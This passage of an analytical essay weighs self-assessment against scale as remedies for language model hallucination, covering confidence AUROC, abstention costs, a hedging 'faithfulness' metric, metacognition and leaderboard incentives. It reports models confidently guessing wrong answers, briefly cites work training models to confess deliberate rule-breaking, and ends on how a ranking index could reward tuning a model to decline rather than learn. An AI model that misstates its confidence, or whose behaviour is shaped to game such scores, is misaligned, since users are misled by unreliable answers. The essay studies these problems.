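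These are mostly older models, and future methods may do better than the best published ones. But newer results on factual questions haven't clearly exceeded that range. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 on SimpleQA.

Gemini 4 Carbon's results on v1.1 allow a rough check on a current model. Suppose it would get 68% of the questions right if it answered all of them, as Claude Fable 5.1 would. It then gives 86% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones, and withholds the rest. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86 if answering and declining count as two levels of confidence. If it would get 75% right, it is withholding more right answers, and the AUROC falls to 0.80. A finer measure of its confidence might separate right answers from wrong ones better than these yes-or-no decisions do. On either assumption, Carbon is near the top of the published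 range but well below perfect separation.

The main objection to this step is that models may already represent the truth internally, so researchers only need better probes to read it. Yona and colleagues agree that better probes are worth looking for. They doubt the search will succeed for rare facts, because it assumes a single representation of truth that works for all of them, and because existing probes generalise poorly to new kinds of question. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking and found that the ability did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent.

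That inference is plausible for errors that a model makes with full confidence. But Damani and colleagues showed that training alone can make a model's stated confidence considerably more informative, so some of the failure comes from how models use their uncertainty.

### What eliminating errors would cost

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues described earlier, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant losing 52% of the right answers when the AUROC was 0.71. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more, which they say no published method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge.

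The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. After discarding 52% of its right answers, the model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so 12% of the answers a user sees are still wrong. Under the confidence distributions in the paper's appendix, the model would have to discard over 90% of its right answers to reduce that share to 5%.

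A model gives up fewer right answers if the target is less strict or if it ranks its answers better. If Gemini 4 Carbon would otherwise match Fable's 68% accuracy, it gives up about 14% of its right answers to cut its wrong ones from 32 to about 5 per 100 questions. That is a much better trade than in the simulation, and many users would accept it. But if Carbon would otherwise be more accurate than Fable, it is giving up more right answers than this.

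Yona and colleagues also point to results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models attempted nearly every question, and those that abstained often had much lower accuracy. No model combined high accuracy with few wrong answers. They conclude that developers are usually unwilling to lose right answers. This may be changing with Google's recent models, since Carbon is right on about 93% of the questions it attempts and still leads on net score. Carbon's results come from a different test, so they don't show that it would combine high accuracy with few wrong answers on SimpleQA Verified.

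### Whether hedging avoids the cost

Yona and colleagues want models to give their doubtful answers with an honest warning instead of withholding them. To measure this, they compare two numbers for each claim. The model's internal confidence is the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. The other number, which they call decisiveness, is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone, with a language model standing in for the reader. Then

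**faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|**

If eight of ten repeated answers agree that a politician was born in 1961, internal confidence is 0.8. A reply that a reader would believe with 70% probability then has a faithfulness of 0.9. A model that states everything flatly could still average a high score on easy questions, where it is usually confident, so the researchers give every level of internal confidence equal weight. Wording that is unrelated to confidence then scores 0.5, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

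They argue that this goal is achievable even if perfect separation is not, because the model only has to match its words to its own state, which it can in principle compute, whether or not that state corresponds to the truth. One obstacle they identify is that training examples that pair particular questions with "I don't know" go out of date as the model learns, and can then train it to express doubt about questions it can answer. Another is that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which would look like self-assessment without being based on its internal state.

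The weak point of this argument is that faithfulness makes the goal achievable but doesn't make it useful. A model that always repeats the same misconception is faithful when it claims to be certain. Yona and colleagues' example of how hedging preserves useful information assumes a model that is right on 60% of the answers it holds with 60% confidence. Such a model has to be calibrated, and they acknowledge that post-training tends to damage calibration.

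If the confidence is calibrated, the case for hedging is strong. On the earlier scale, where a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses L, using an answer that the model correctly marks as 60% likely earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4L points. A reader for whom L is below 1.5 should use the answer, and anyone else can ignore it. The hedged answer is therefore worth at least as much as "I don't know", provided that readers lose nothing by ignoring it. But a reader with an L of 3 who overlooks the hedge and uses such answers loses an average of 0.6 points on each. The choice between hedging and abstaining depends heavily on whether readers use the hedges.

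AA-Omniscience can't settle this question because it gives hedged answers no credit. One example in its grading instructions is about who invented the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. A reply that admits not knowing but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet counts as not attempted, although Ginet is correct. A model that learned to express its uncertainty more faithfully in this way would gain nothing in accuracy.

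Another objection is that search makes self-assessment unnecessary, because a model can look everything up. Yona and colleagues reply that search solves the problem of storing facts, but the model still has to decide when to search and what to believe when sources conflict. They cite studies in which search agents used their tools far more than necessary. The search rule in the previous section implies that this reply is convincing as long as searches take time or money, or sometimes return false information.

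### Whether AI particularly lacks metacognition

*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of human wisdom. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, begin with problems that people have no clear method for solving, for instance because values conflict or the situation is new. People approach these problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal procedures. These often conflict, so people also need metacognitive strategies to choose among them, look for missing information and reject implausible results.

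Johnson and colleagues give the example of a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. She has to recognise the limits of her knowledge, find someone who knows more, judge whether his knowledge applies and defer to it. They argue that AI systems are especially weak at this kind of metacognition, and that improving it would make these systems more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

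The article contains no new experiment, and the evidence it cites is mixed. Language models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. But they can also monitor and control some of their own internal activity, sort maths problems by the method needed to solve them, and judge whether a step in an easier problem went in the right direction. Johnson and colleagues call these latter abilities rudimentary.

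This supports the claim that models have metacognitive weaknesses, but showing that metacognition is their greatest weakness would require measuring it and other abilities on comparable scales. Johnson and colleagues say that existing tests mostly cover confidence calibration and don't capture the richer skill they have in mind, such as balancing several people's viewpoints. Most of the evidence in this debate therefore concerns a narrower ability than the one they consider most important.

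They offer two reasons why more training may not be enough. Training usually rewards a model's output rather than its reasoning, so a model can learn to imitate wise decisions without a sound way of reaching them. The design of current models may also be unsuitable, because later layers don't feed information back to earlier ones while the model produces a token. They compare this to a squirrel, which won't learn to talk however much language it hears.

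Johnson and colleagues present the second reason only as a possibility, and some evidence counts against a strong version of it. A reasoning model reads its own earlier tokens, so it can return to a doubtful step even without feedback between layers. Reinforcement learning has also improved models' stated confidence without changing their design. Neither point shows that training could produce the cardiologist's judgement.

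Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding a model during training only when it chooses both the right strategy and the right answer. They also suggest adding checkpoints that pause the model when its confidence drops, a separate module that audits its reasoning, and reliability ratings for its sources, updated with experience. These are suggestions for research, and they report no comparison with simply training a larger model. They list as an open question where metacognition would help too little to be worth adding.

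### The case for scale

The simplest argument for putting scale first is that a model that knows more has less to be uncertain about. With search, GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so it could be wrong on at most 4.9% even if it never abstained. On a different test, Gemini 4 Carbon achieves a similar rate of wrong answers when answering from memory, but only by leaving more than a third of the questions unanswered.

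Warnings also lose value as errors become rare. Suppose a model's warnings catch 80% of its wrong answers but also appear on 20% of its right ones. If it is right 60% of the time, it issues 44 warnings per 100 answers, and 73% of them are justified. If it is right 98% of the time, it issues 21 warnings, and only 8% are justified. Users would have good reason to ignore them. Unless the warnings also get better at separating wrong answers from right ones, a very knowledgeable model might do better without them in low-stakes uses.

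In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that benefit from more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems built around human ideas of how to solve a problem. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where adding human knowledge helped at first but search and learning on a larger scale eventually worked better. On this view, larger general models may also overtake machinery designed specifically for self-assessment.

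Sutton's argument applies directly to some of the remedies that Johnson and colleagues propose, such as hand-designed checkpoints and auditing modules, but it is a weaker objection to training models with a reward that includes the Brier score. Training with that reward is also a general learning method, because the reward specifies what the model should achieve without specifying how, and a developer can apply more data and compute to it. The reward changes the goal of training. If a general method rewards only right answers, the model will learn to guess, and more compute will make it better at guessing.

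Proponents of scale can also argue that self-assessment improves with capability. Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models were better at evaluating their own answers, and in the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, the larger models' stated confidence ranked their answers better. A model with wider knowledge also has more to check a doubtful answer against. But stated confidence did not improve in this way in the Llama family. And Claude Fable 5.1 had the greatest knowledge in one ranking, yet it answered most of the questions it got no credit for instead of declining them. Greater capability may give a model a better signal of doubt, but developers still have to train the model to act on it.

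Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge matters even for models that can search, because a model often needs some knowledge to search well. One that doesn't recognise an acronym or the context of a request may look for the wrong thing. Knowing more also lets a model avoid unnecessary searches, which take time and money. They value self-assessment equally in such systems, and suggest that Claude 4.5 Haiku, which knows little but seldom guesses, may suit work where tools supply the missing facts.

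Scaling has clear limits on two kinds of question. Learning rare facts requires a disproportionate increase in parameters or text, and some facts are absent from any text a developer could collect. Other questions have no answer or leave out information the model needs, and size made little difference to how often the Llama 3.1 models recognised them. How much these limits count against scaling depends on how often users ask such questions. Benchmarks don't measure this, because researchers choose their questions to be hard or unanswerable.

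The share of difficult questions may not fall as models improve, because people who find a model reliable on simple questions are likely to give it harder ones. Yona and colleagues add that more sophisticated output is harder for users to check, so honest warnings become more important as capability grows. If users stop checking the answers of a model that is wrong 2% of the time, it may do more harm than one that is wrong 20% of the time.

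### Whether users and markets prefer confidence

Self-assessment faces a commercial objection even if it works. Users may prefer decisive answers, and a developer whose chatbot often hedges or declines may lose them to one whose chatbot doesn't. Yona and colleagues recognise that this preference may partly explain why models trained on human ratings sound so decisive.

They reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, where invention is often the aim. In long replies, a model could also flag only one date or one line of code and state the rest plainly. Artificial Analysis similarly considers guessing harmful when someone wants a fact, but potentially useful in a task such as writing new code, where a failed attempt may do little damage.

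This reply reduces the annoyance of hedging but doesn't answer the objection for factual questions, which are the ones the proposal covers. Yona and colleagues present no data on what users choose for those questions. Someone comparing two chatbots usually sees at once that one has declined to answer, but may never discover that the other's answer was wrong. User ratings could therefore favour guessing even if users would prefer honesty once they learned which answers were false. Businesses that check results or pay for errors have more reason to choose a cautious model.

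Published rankings give developers mixed incentives. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index despite its 86% hallucination rate. The index has since changed, and version 5.0.1 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 and another 5% to avoiding a high hallucination rate.

These weights seem to favour knowledge two to one, but they work quite differently for a model like Claude Fable 5.1, which gets about 68 questions right and 22 wrong out of 100. Turning one wrong answer into a right one would add about 0.15 points to its index, while turning it into "I don't know" would add about 0.16. Learning the answer to a question it had previously declined would lower its index by about 0.01, because the same 22 errors would make up a larger share of the responses that weren't correct. A developer trying to maximise such a model's index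 would therefore have slightly more reason to make it decline a question it gets wrong than to teach it the answer.
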